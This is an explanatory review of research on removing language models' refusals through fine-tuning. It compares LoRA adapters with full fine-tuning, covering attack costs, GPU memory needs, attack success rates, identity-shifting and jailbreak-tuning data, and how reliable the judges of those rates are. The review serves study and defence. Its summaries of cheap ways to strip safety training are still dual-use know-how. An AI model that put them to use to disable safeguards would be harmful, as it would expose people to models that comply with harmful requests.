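# Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning in the removal of safety training from language models

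## Safety training, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and fine-tuning, which is shorter training on chosen examples, then turns it into a usable assistant. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

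Fine-tuning can continue after the developer releases a model, and further rounds can weaken or remove its refusals. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights, by training a small addition to them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used it on a single graphics processor (GPU) to reduce a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. Because such a small addition is enough, researchers have asked what measurable share of a model its safety behaviour occupies.

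### How safety training produces refusals

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of harmful requests and refusals. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(refusal | request), which makes the refusal more probable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used such a dataset to teach refusals to models that had become less safe while learning to reason. The other common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or other models standing in for them, distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones, and training makes the model more likely to give the responses they favour. Meta used both supervised fine-tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on Llama 2-Chat, the model family in many early experiments on removing refusals.

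Both methods shift the probabilities of the model's responses without deleting what it learned in pretraining, and the same procedure with different target responses can shift the probabilities back. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write harmful fine-tuning as the same minimisation of −log p(response | request), starting from the safety-trained weights, with compliant responses in place of refusals.

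Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, measured this reversal. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with no safety training, taught it to refuse, and then fine-tuned it on a sentiment-classification task with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. As the harmful share grew, the model gave more harmful answers, while its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed. Its loss on the original refusal examples rose, which Huang and colleagues describe as forgetting. Longer training on harmful examples also lowered its loss on harmful examples it had never seen, so it was not simply memorising the new data. Both rounds of training used LoRA, however, so the results show low-rank training undoing safety training that was itself low-rank. A commercial developer's safety training is also much more extensive.

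### Who can fine-tune a released model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it. The person fine-tuning chooses the data, the algorithm and the part of the model to change, and the original developer cannot intervene.

Customers fine-tune a closed model through the provider's service. They upload examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and they can query the result but never receive the weights. Huang and colleagues' threat model assumes that the user controls only the data and the provider controls everything else. This was nearly true when Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, because the only setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. Customers of such a service could not choose between training an adapter and training the full set of weights,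 so experiments that compare the two need open weights.

OpenAI has since narrowed this kind of access. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to a company email quoted in a forum post, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies offer broader access. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service whose customers supply the training loop and the loss function as well as the data, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises much the same for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Customers of these services have much of the control that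 the threat model assumes only the provider has.

### Measuring refusals

Studies in this area often report two measures. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share it complies with, as judged by phrase matching, a classifier or another model. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a response can neither refuse nor help, for instance by going off topic.

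Phrase matching is the easiest way to get either number. A program searches each response for stock expressions such as "I'm sorry" and counts a refusal if it finds one. Lermen and colleagues measured refusals this way. On one of their two benchmarks, a person also read all 886 responses from the 70-billion-parameter model and added the refusals the program had missed. That person was looking for refusals, though, and a low refusal count does not show that the answers were useful.

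The alternative is to have a model judge the responses. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), and reported the share of responses that scored 5. They also checked the same responses, which answered 330 harmful requests, against a list of 49 phrases, so the two methods can be compared directly.

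| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No refusal phrase found | Score of 5 from GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before harmful fine-tuning | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| After harmful fine-tuning, smallest dataset | 77.0% | 88.8% |
| After harmful fine-tuning, largest dataset | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Before benign fine-tuning | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| After benign fine-tuning, one pass | 44.6% | 31.8% |
| After benign fine-tuning, five passes | 37.3% | 23.0% |

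(The two starting points differ because the experiments used different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.)

Phrase matching gave a figure about 12 points below the judge's after harmful fine-tuning on the smallest dataset, but 11 to 14 points above it after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary task data with no harmful intent. Qi and colleagues examined individual disagreements and found errors in both directions. Some responses complied in full but added a warning containing a word like "illegal", and the program counted them as refusals. Others contained no stock phrase but turned a harmful request into a responsible article, and the program counted them as successes. Part of the gap also arises because the judge's figure leaves out responses that scored 4. Four of the researchers scored 400 responses to check the judge. Cohen's kappa,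 a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not.

Model judges also disagree with each other, partly because their designers define success differently. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. JailbreakRadar counts indirect or incomplete help as success, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. Five of the six judges ran on the same underlying language model, so differences among those five come from their definitions and procedures. On one set of 400 responses, the judges' F1 scores, which penalize both missed successes and false alarms, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. JADES scored highest. Its designers had also built that dataset, but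 it scored highest on the other dataset too.

Methods with similar overall agreement can differ in their rates of false positives, which directly inflate attack success. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares a phrase-matching rule, a classifier and the safety model Llama Guard. All three had agreement scores of around 80%, but the phrase rule had a false positive rate of 23%, and Llama Guard had the lowest rate.

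The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked model judges against 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because people labelled only the responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The responses also came from adversarial prompts to models that still had their safety training, and a fine-tuned model that complies openly may be easier to judge. But the audit also found that judges do worse on models their makers did not validate them on, which include any newly fine-tuned model.

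Using human raters does not settle which responses are harmful, because the raters also need a definition. Those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) objects to this standard. It found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the answers are often poor. Its evaluator therefore scores how specific and convincing an answer is. An attack that produced fluent nonsense would score very well by the first standard and badly by the second.

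Rewriting the judge's instructions does not reliably fix this. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new definitions of safety and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when a definition differed from the one they had learned in training. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that subject matter also affects performance, with judges better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Tailored financial advice is one of the 11 categories in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, so an average score across the benchmark combines categories that a judge assesses well with ones it assesses badly.

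Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. Comparisons within one study, with one judge and one set of requests, are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. They can still mislead, because the error in Qi and colleagues' phrase matching depended on which kind of fine-tuning the model had undergone. If the attack success rates for an adapter and for full fine-tuning differ by ten points and come from different judges, the difference may well mean nothing.

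### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, to W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape. It does this for every weight matrix in the model at once. The method is flexible but uses a lot of memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory.

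Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is the general name for methods that change or add only a small number of parameters. LoRA is the most widely used of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and write the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. Multiplying an input by A compresses it to r numbers, and multiplying those by B expands them into a correction to the layer's output. The rank of BA, meaning the number of independent directions in its output, is therefore at most r. The person training the adapter chooses r, called the adapter rank, in advance. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, one can add BA to W and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the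 finished model has the same size and speed as a fully fine-tuned one.

The multiplier α/r is called the scaling factor. Hu and colleagues note that, with the usual optimiser, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so they set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. This complicates experiments on rank, because doubling r while keeping α constant halves the scaling factor, and the runs then differ in the strength of the update as well as its rank.

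The matrices that receive adapters are called the target modules. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of repeated layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (the MLP), which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues later found, in ordinary instruction tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, that adapters on attention matrices alone did not match full fine-tuning, but adapters on every linear layer did, and the choice of r made no difference. Hu and colleagues also note that with adapters on all the matrices and r as large as the matrices allow, LoRA has roughly the same freedom as full fine-tuning.

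*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA adds prominent new directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices it adapts, and that full fine-tuning does not. A LoRA run at rank 2,048 also produced none.

QLoRA is LoRA applied to frozen weights stored at reduced precision. Dettmers and colleagues stored the original weights in 4 bits each, converted them to 16 bits whenever a multiplication needed them, and trained 16-bit adapters. This cut the memory needed for a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. Lermen and colleagues, who used 8-bit weights, say a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 GB at that precision and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. A comparison of QLoRA with full fine-tuning therefore changes both the form of the update and the precision of the underlying weights. Dettmers and colleagues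 found that the lower precision did not reduce performance, but they measured ordinary tasks, not refusals.

A few other PEFT methods appear in the safety literature. Prompt tuning trains a short sequence of artificial token vectors placed before the user's input. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors inside the attention block of every layer. LLaMA-Adapter adds trained prompt vectors to the upper layers only, behind a gate that starts at zero so that their influence grows gradually. IA3 trains vectors that rescale some of the model's activations, the numbers a layer computes as it processes text.

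### Counting the parameters

An adapter on a matrix with d rows and k columns has r × (d + k) trainable numbers, against d × k in the matrix itself, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Consider a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and attach rank-8 adapters to two square attention matrices in each layer. Each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. Its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. There are 64 such matrices, so the total is

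8 × 8,192 × 64 = 4,194,304

or about 0.06% of the model. At rank 1 the total falls to 524,288, which is less than 0.01%. The saving grows with the size of the model. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that rank-4 adapters on two matrices per layer take up 35 MB, where a full copy of the model takes 350 GB.

### Stable rank

Ordinary rank is a crude measure of a change made by training, because it counts every direction equally, however small the change along it. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a singular value that gives the matrix's strength along it. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The stable rank takes their sizes into account by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value.

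Suppose a change has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. Its ordinary rank is 4, but its stable rank is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.03, since nearly all of the change lies along one direction. If all four values were 10, the stable rank would be 4. According to *Beyond Low-Rank Tuning* (2025), stable rank is convenient because it never exceeds the ordinary rank, barely moves when the matrix changes slightly, and stays the same when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. The scaling factor α/r therefore doesn't affect the stable rank once training is over.

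Stable rank can mislead whether it is low or high. A stable rank of 1.03 means that most of the change lies in one direction, but a model's refusals could in principle depend on one of the three weak directions. A high stable rank does not require many strong directions. One singular value of 10 together with 4,000 values of 1 gives (100 + 4,000) / 100 = 41, although one direction is ten times stronger than any other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers after full fine-tuning for safety, which is compatible with a few important directions and many small changes in others.

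### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims that safety is "low-rank" or "low-dimensional" can refer to any of four quantities.

| Quantity | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter rank | The most directions an adapter may change in one matrix, fixed before training | 8 |
| Stable rank of the learned change | How concentrated the change to one matrix turned out to be, measured after training | 1.06 |
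| Trainable parameters | How many numbers training may adjust across the whole model | 4,194,304 |
| Activation directions that carry refusal | How many directions in the model's internal activations are associated with refusing | 1, in the simplest account |

An adapter's rank sets only the maximum rank of the change it can learn. Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PoLAR*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on commonsense reasoning with rank-32 adapters, and some of the resulting changes had a stable rank as low as 1.06. They regard this as a defect because the adapter leaves most of its capacity unused, and they designed a variant that spreads the change more evenly. In safety experiments, if a rank-32 adapter and a rank-1 adapter remove refusals equally well, the reason may be that both learned a nearly rank-1 change. The experiment would then have compared adapters that differ mainly in their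 nominal rank, with little difference in the kind of update they learned.

Rank alone also does not determine the parameter count. Rank-8 adapters on 64 matrices and rank-64 adapters on 8 matrices of the same size both have 4,194,304 trainable parameters, but the first set makes a low-rank change across the whole model and the second makes a higher-rank change in a few places. If an experiment raises the rank and keeps the same target modules, the parameter count rises in proportion, so researchers cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of parameter count.

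The number of activation directions involved in refusal is a property of the model, not the adapter. These are directions in the vectors that pass between layers as the model reads a request. Work on the refusal direction suggests that one of them largely determines whether the model refuses. The success of rank-1 adapters does not establish this, because rank applies to each matrix separately. Rank-1 adapters on 64 matrices make 64 separate changes, each of which can write in a different direction, and the effects of early layers pass through all the later ones. A successful rank-1 adapter is therefore compatible with refusal occupying one activation direction or several dozen.

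## Removing refusals from models of up to 70 billion parameters on one GPU

Meta put a lot of work into the refusals of Llama 2-Chat, which it released in July 2023. Besides supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, it used safety context distillation (*Llama 2*, 2023). The model answered requests that began with an instruction to be safe, and Meta then fine-tuned it to give the same answers without the instruction. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the supervised step alone. In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a small adapter could undo this training on a small budget.

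They fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions with LoRA on synthetic examples of compliance, keeping the original weights frozen in 8 bits. They used one GPU and spent less than $200 in total on renting it and generating the data.

After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set. Lermen and colleagues thought AdvBench was too repetitive (24 of its instructions are variations on one request), so they also used their own benchmark, RefusalBench, which has 783 requests in seven categories of misuse. The original model refused 744 of these (95%), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model's count includes any refusals that phrase matching missed but the human reader found.

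After training, they added 103 test requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. This raised the overall refusal rate to 1.9%, which implies about a dozen refusals among the 103. The loss of refusals therefore carried over to a new subject, although many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless, which made them a weak test. With a simple jailbreak prompt, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of AdvBench requests, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none.

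General ability hardly changed. The 70-billion-parameter model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. A 2024 revision added Mixtral with 4-bit weights, and Mixtral's scores on both tests fell by less than one percentage point.

However, multiple-choice tests can miss some kinds of damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions stayed at 73%, but its score for open-ended answers to harmless trivia questions, as rated by another model, fell from 93% to 70%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the same score fell from 96% to 85%. The adapter of Lermen and colleagues may have done similar damage that their benchmarks could not detect.

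### Why a 70-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU

Dettmers and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model takes 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per weight. A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, which the optimiser uses to update it, takes another 2. The usual optimiser also keeps two running averages for every weight, at 4 bytes each. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 840 GB, or eleven GPUs with 80 GB each.

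LoRA avoids most of the memory that gradients and running averages take up, because only the adapter needs them. The frozen weights must still be in memory, and at 16 bits those of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB.

Quantization reduces the memory needed for the weights by rounding each one to one of 256 values at 8 bits, or 16 values at 4 bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model then take about 70 GB or 35 GB. Full fine-tuning cannot easily use quantized weights, because it makes many tiny changes to them, and rounding would erase changes much smaller than the gap between two permitted values. LoRA keeps the rounded weights fixed and trains only A and B, which stay at 16 bits.

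LoRA alone would not have been enough to train the largest of these models on one GPU. *ModuLoRA* (2023) measured the memory needed to train a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one short text at a time. LoRA on full-precision weights took 360 GB, and 4-bit QLoRA took 37 GB.

The adapter takes up very little memory. In an example from Dettmers and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 5,048 MB in 4 bits and its adapter takes 26 MB, so doubling the rank would add only about 26 MB. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to train an adapter, but not to choose a very low rank.

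Training also needs memory for intermediate values, which grows with the number and length of the texts processed together. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B takes up 76 GB at 8 bits, but that training it took 174 GB with four examples at a time and 258 GB with eight. At 4 bits, training took 43 GB. The 70 to 80 GB that Lermen and colleagues give for 8 bits is therefore close to the size of the weights alone, which leaves little room for anything else on an 80 GB card. One way to save memory is to recompute intermediate values when needed instead of storing them. In the 7-billion-parameter example, this cut the memory for one kind of intermediate value from 567 MB to 18 MB per text.

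*AQLoRA* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's weights do not fit on a 24 GB consumer card at 16-bit precision, while quantized methods load the model in 9 to 11 GB of memory.

### BadLlama and Badllama 3

On October 31, 2023, Gade and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Lermen's, posted their own experiment on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. It also cost less than $200, while they estimated that the computing used to pretrain the model cost about $553,000. Measured by phrase matching, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99% to 2%.

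Their evaluation on RefusalBench was more careful. Three people judged each response without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned model followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech. Another rater scored how useful the answers were, to catch evasive ones that phrase matching would count as compliance. The average score in each category was between "moderately" and "very helpful", so the low refusal rate did not come mainly from evasive answers. However, these results are for a model with 13 billion parameters, and the usefulness scores come from one person.

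It is unclear whether Gade and colleagues trained an adapter. They write that the cost stayed below $200 "even without any Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning techniques", which suggests full fine-tuning. But *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a later paper from the same organisation, Palisade Research, describes the experiment as 8-bit QLoRA that took tens of hours. The budget was enough for either method, since $200 bought about 130 GPU-hours at the price Gade and colleagues assumed. They withheld their training method, so their result can't be used as a full fine-tuning comparison for the adapter experiments.

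Volkov's own experiments, from July 2024, measured how little GPU time it took to remove refusals from Llama 3. All times below are for a single GPU.

| Model and method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, QLoRA | 5 minutes | under $0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, QLoRA | 45 minutes | under $2.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, fastest newer method | 1 minute | not given |
| Llama 3 70B, fastest newer method | 30 minutes | not given |

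The finished adapters were under 100 MB, so one person can do the training and share a small file that others add to their own copy of the model. At 16 bits per number, 100 MB holds 50 million numbers, which is about 0.07% of the number of weights in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Volkov says that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation from an ordinary instruction-tuning run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is also between models with the same MMLU score, not the same size, so part of the drop comes from an 8-billion-parameter model reaching a score that once required 65 billion parameters.

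A classifier judged the responses on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. In every category except copyright, QLoRA raised the 70-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from between 6 and 40% to between 91 and 100%. The copyright rate was 33% before and 32% after. To succeed on copyright requests, the model must reproduce protected text correctly, which depends on what it has memorised, and fine-tuning it to comply does not teach it the text.

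In the other categories, an attempt counts as a success even if it fails. Volkov warns that a model with a high score may be producing gibberish. He reports minimal loss of general ability, but on mathematical word problems the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76% to 68% and the larger model's from 92% to 87%. These scores came from shortened versions of the benchmarks, so some of the drop may be noise.

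### Newer and larger open models

Many recent open models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because all the experts must be available. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 18 GB in 4 bits, though it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

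In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight mixture-of-experts models with rank-8 adapters, loading the two largest in 4-bit precision. Dombrowski and colleagues used rank-64 adapters on conventional models of up to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of the larger models in the two studies answered.

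| Model | Parameters | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 2% | 84% | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | 1% | 67% | Kim and colleagues |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 2% | 83% | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 7% | 79% | Kim and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 7% | 78% | Kim and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 18% | 78% | Dombrowski and colleagues |
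| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 21% | 92% | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3% | 80% | Dombrowski and colleagues |

Both studies used a model as judge, so these results do not depend on phrase matching. Rows from different studies are not comparable, because the judges and requests differed and the figures from Dombrowski and colleagues cover only biology requests.

Larger size did not protect models from losing their refusals. In the Llama 3 family, the share of biology requests answered after fine-tuning rose from 58% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 80% for the largest. The mixture-of-experts design did not protect models either, even though Kim and colleagues attached adapters only to attention matrices and left the experts and routing networks frozen. The adapters made up between 0.01% and 0.02% of each model. Some models also lost general ability. On a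 corrected version of MMLU, Mixtral 8x22B's score fell from 79% to 67%, while Llama 4 Scout's fell by less than one point.

One GPU isn't enough for the largest models. At 4 bits per weight, an 80 GB GPU can hold at most 160 billion weights, with no memory left for training. Kim and colleagues used between one and four GPUs, depending on the experiment. Dombrowski and colleagues needed eight for the 405-billion-parameter model, although they stored it at 8 bits per weight.

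In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI also brought refusals on the company's own gpt-oss-120b close to 0%, without reducing its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, to simulate an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The result confirms that refusals can be removed from a model of this size, but it is only weak evidence about what cheap adapters can do.

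### Rank and full fine-tuning at 70 billion parameters

Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and exact method to make misuse harder. They also do not state the adapter's rank, so their paper cannot show how small a change was enough. They suggest that future defences might guarantee robustness against LoRA up to a certain rank, but their results do not indicate what that limit should be.

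The size of Volkov's adapter, under 100 MB, gives a rough upper bound on its rank. In *FinLoRA*, rank-8 adapters on Llama 3 70B had 22 million parameters. If Volkov's adapter covered the same matrices and used 16-bit numbers, its rank was at most 17. The limit would be higher with fewer matrices and lower with more.

None of these studies varied the rank systematically. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 both removed most refusals, but Kim and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues used different models, training data and judges, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of rank.

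None of these studies ran full fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can train all of a model's weights, but they used LoRA for every model they reported. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods on their smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. It gave unsafe answers to 58% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 62% after LoRA. TamperBench, a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, has since added runs at 32 and 70 billion parameters. The single-GPU experiments show that an adapter can remove nearly all measured refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model. They cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have removed more refusals or done less damage to the model's other abilities, because they did not include a full fine-tuning run on the same model and data.

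## Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Most direct comparisons of adapters with full fine-tuning use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to fine-tune in full. Some also include PEFT methods other than LoRA, and some use benign as well as harmful data.

### Llama 2 in 2023

In an early comparison from October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat in full and with three PEFT methods, on three datasets. The harmful dataset had 100 examples of complying with harmful requests. The identity-shifting dataset used only ten examples, none explicitly harmful, to give the model a new identity as an assistant that always obeys. The benign dataset was Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The table gives the share of answers to 330 harmful requests that the GPT-4 judge scored 5, the worst score.

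| Training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| Identity-shifting data | 0% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

On the harmful examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by two answers out of 330. On the identity-shifting data, LoRA produced 16 fewer of the worst answers than full fine-tuning. If the two methods were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, even before allowing for differences between training runs. These results therefore give no good reason to think that LoRA is weaker. They also don't show how small an update was enough, because the listed settings for these runs omit the adapter's rank.

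LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning did worse on both of these datasets. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, since Qi and colleagues searched for the best settings for each PEFT method. LoRA may have kept up with full fine-tuning because it changes what the weight matrices compute for every token, whereas the other two methods only add trained vectors. On the identity-shifting data, prefix tuning raised the average score only from 1.02 to 1.32 on the five-point scale, and no answer received the highest score.

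In the Alpaca row, by contrast, all three PEFT methods did more damage than full fine-tuning, and about as much as each other. Taken at face value, this suggests that someone with harmless data would be safer training the whole model than an adapter.

### The batch-size confound

That reading is probably wrong. For Alpaca, Qi and colleagues stopped searching for the most damaging settings and used officially recommended ones, to imitate an ordinary user. Those recommendations differ by method. Full fine-tuning used 128 examples per weight update, and the PEFT methods used 16. One pass over the data therefore took about 390 updates for full fine-tuning and about 3,100 for LoRA.

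In a separate experiment, they ran full fine-tuning on Alpaca with four batch sizes and two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). These are the shares of answers with the worst score:

| Full fine-tuning on Alpaca, one pass | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
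| Learning rate 2.5 times higher | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The 16.1% for full fine-tuning in the comparison with LoRA was obtained with the lower learning rate and the largest batch size. At the same learning rate but with LoRA's batch size of 16, full fine-tuning gives 23.6%, compared with 25.2% for LoRA, which reduces the gap from 30 answers to 5.

LoRA's learning rate was still five times the lower of the two in the table. Equal rates would not have made the methods directly comparable either, because the learning rate acts on the weights themselves in full fine-tuning and on the entries of A and B in LoRA, so the same rate can produce quite different changes to the model.

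With the higher learning rate and a batch size of 16, full fine-tuning has a rate of 46.4%, 21 percentage points above LoRA's. Depending on the settings, full fine-tuning is safer than LoRA, about the same, or much worse, so the experiment does not establish which method is safer on benign data.

It is unclear why small batches do more harm. They mean more updates per pass, but that can't fully explain it, because the rate fell slightly, to 13.0%, when Qi and colleagues kept the recommended settings and fully fine-tuned the model for five passes (about 1,950 updates) instead of one. Small batches also give noisier gradient estimates, so individual updates may push the model in directions that have little to do with the task. The choice of benchmark matters too. The same Alpaca run scored only 5.2% on AdvBench, measured by phrase matching.

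### Letting a search choose the settings

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of unequal settings by searching for the best settings for each method. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials, in which a search program chose the learning rate, the number of training steps and, for LoRA, a rank between 8 and 64. Both methods used a batch size of 16, which avoids the confound in the Alpaca comparison, and trained on the same 1,350 harmful examples.

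They then discarded every trial in which the model had lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the most harmful of the rest. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is not a percentage of requests answered.

Averaged over the 21 models, full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. Four other fine-tuning attacks with harmful data give context for that difference. Three are kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style wording to the training conversations, and the fourth uses a French translation of the data.

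| Attack | Form of the update | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | LoRA | 0.84 |
| Plain harmful data | Full | 0.82 |
| Plain harmful data | LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | LoRA | 0.79 |
| French translation | Full | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | LoRA | 0.76 |

Rewording the data changed the score by up to 0.08, while switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA changed it by 0.01. The attack with the highest average score used LoRA, and it was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models.

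The cap on lost ability matters for this comparison because full fine-tuning can badly damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap and took the most harmful trial, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, where guessing would get about 10%. A model that damaged may comply with every request and still be of little use. The cap is imprecise, however, because they measured accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, the cap allows a drop of about 4.5 points, which is only about twice the standard error of the score, so some trials will have passed or failed by chance.

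The averages also call for caution because they mix models with extensive safety training and models with much less. Eight of the 21 are base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning, and five are versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences (some of these versions keep their defences only by losing other abilities). Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack. The search also maximised the reported score, so every figure slightly overstates the attacker's success, though probably by a similar amount for both methods.

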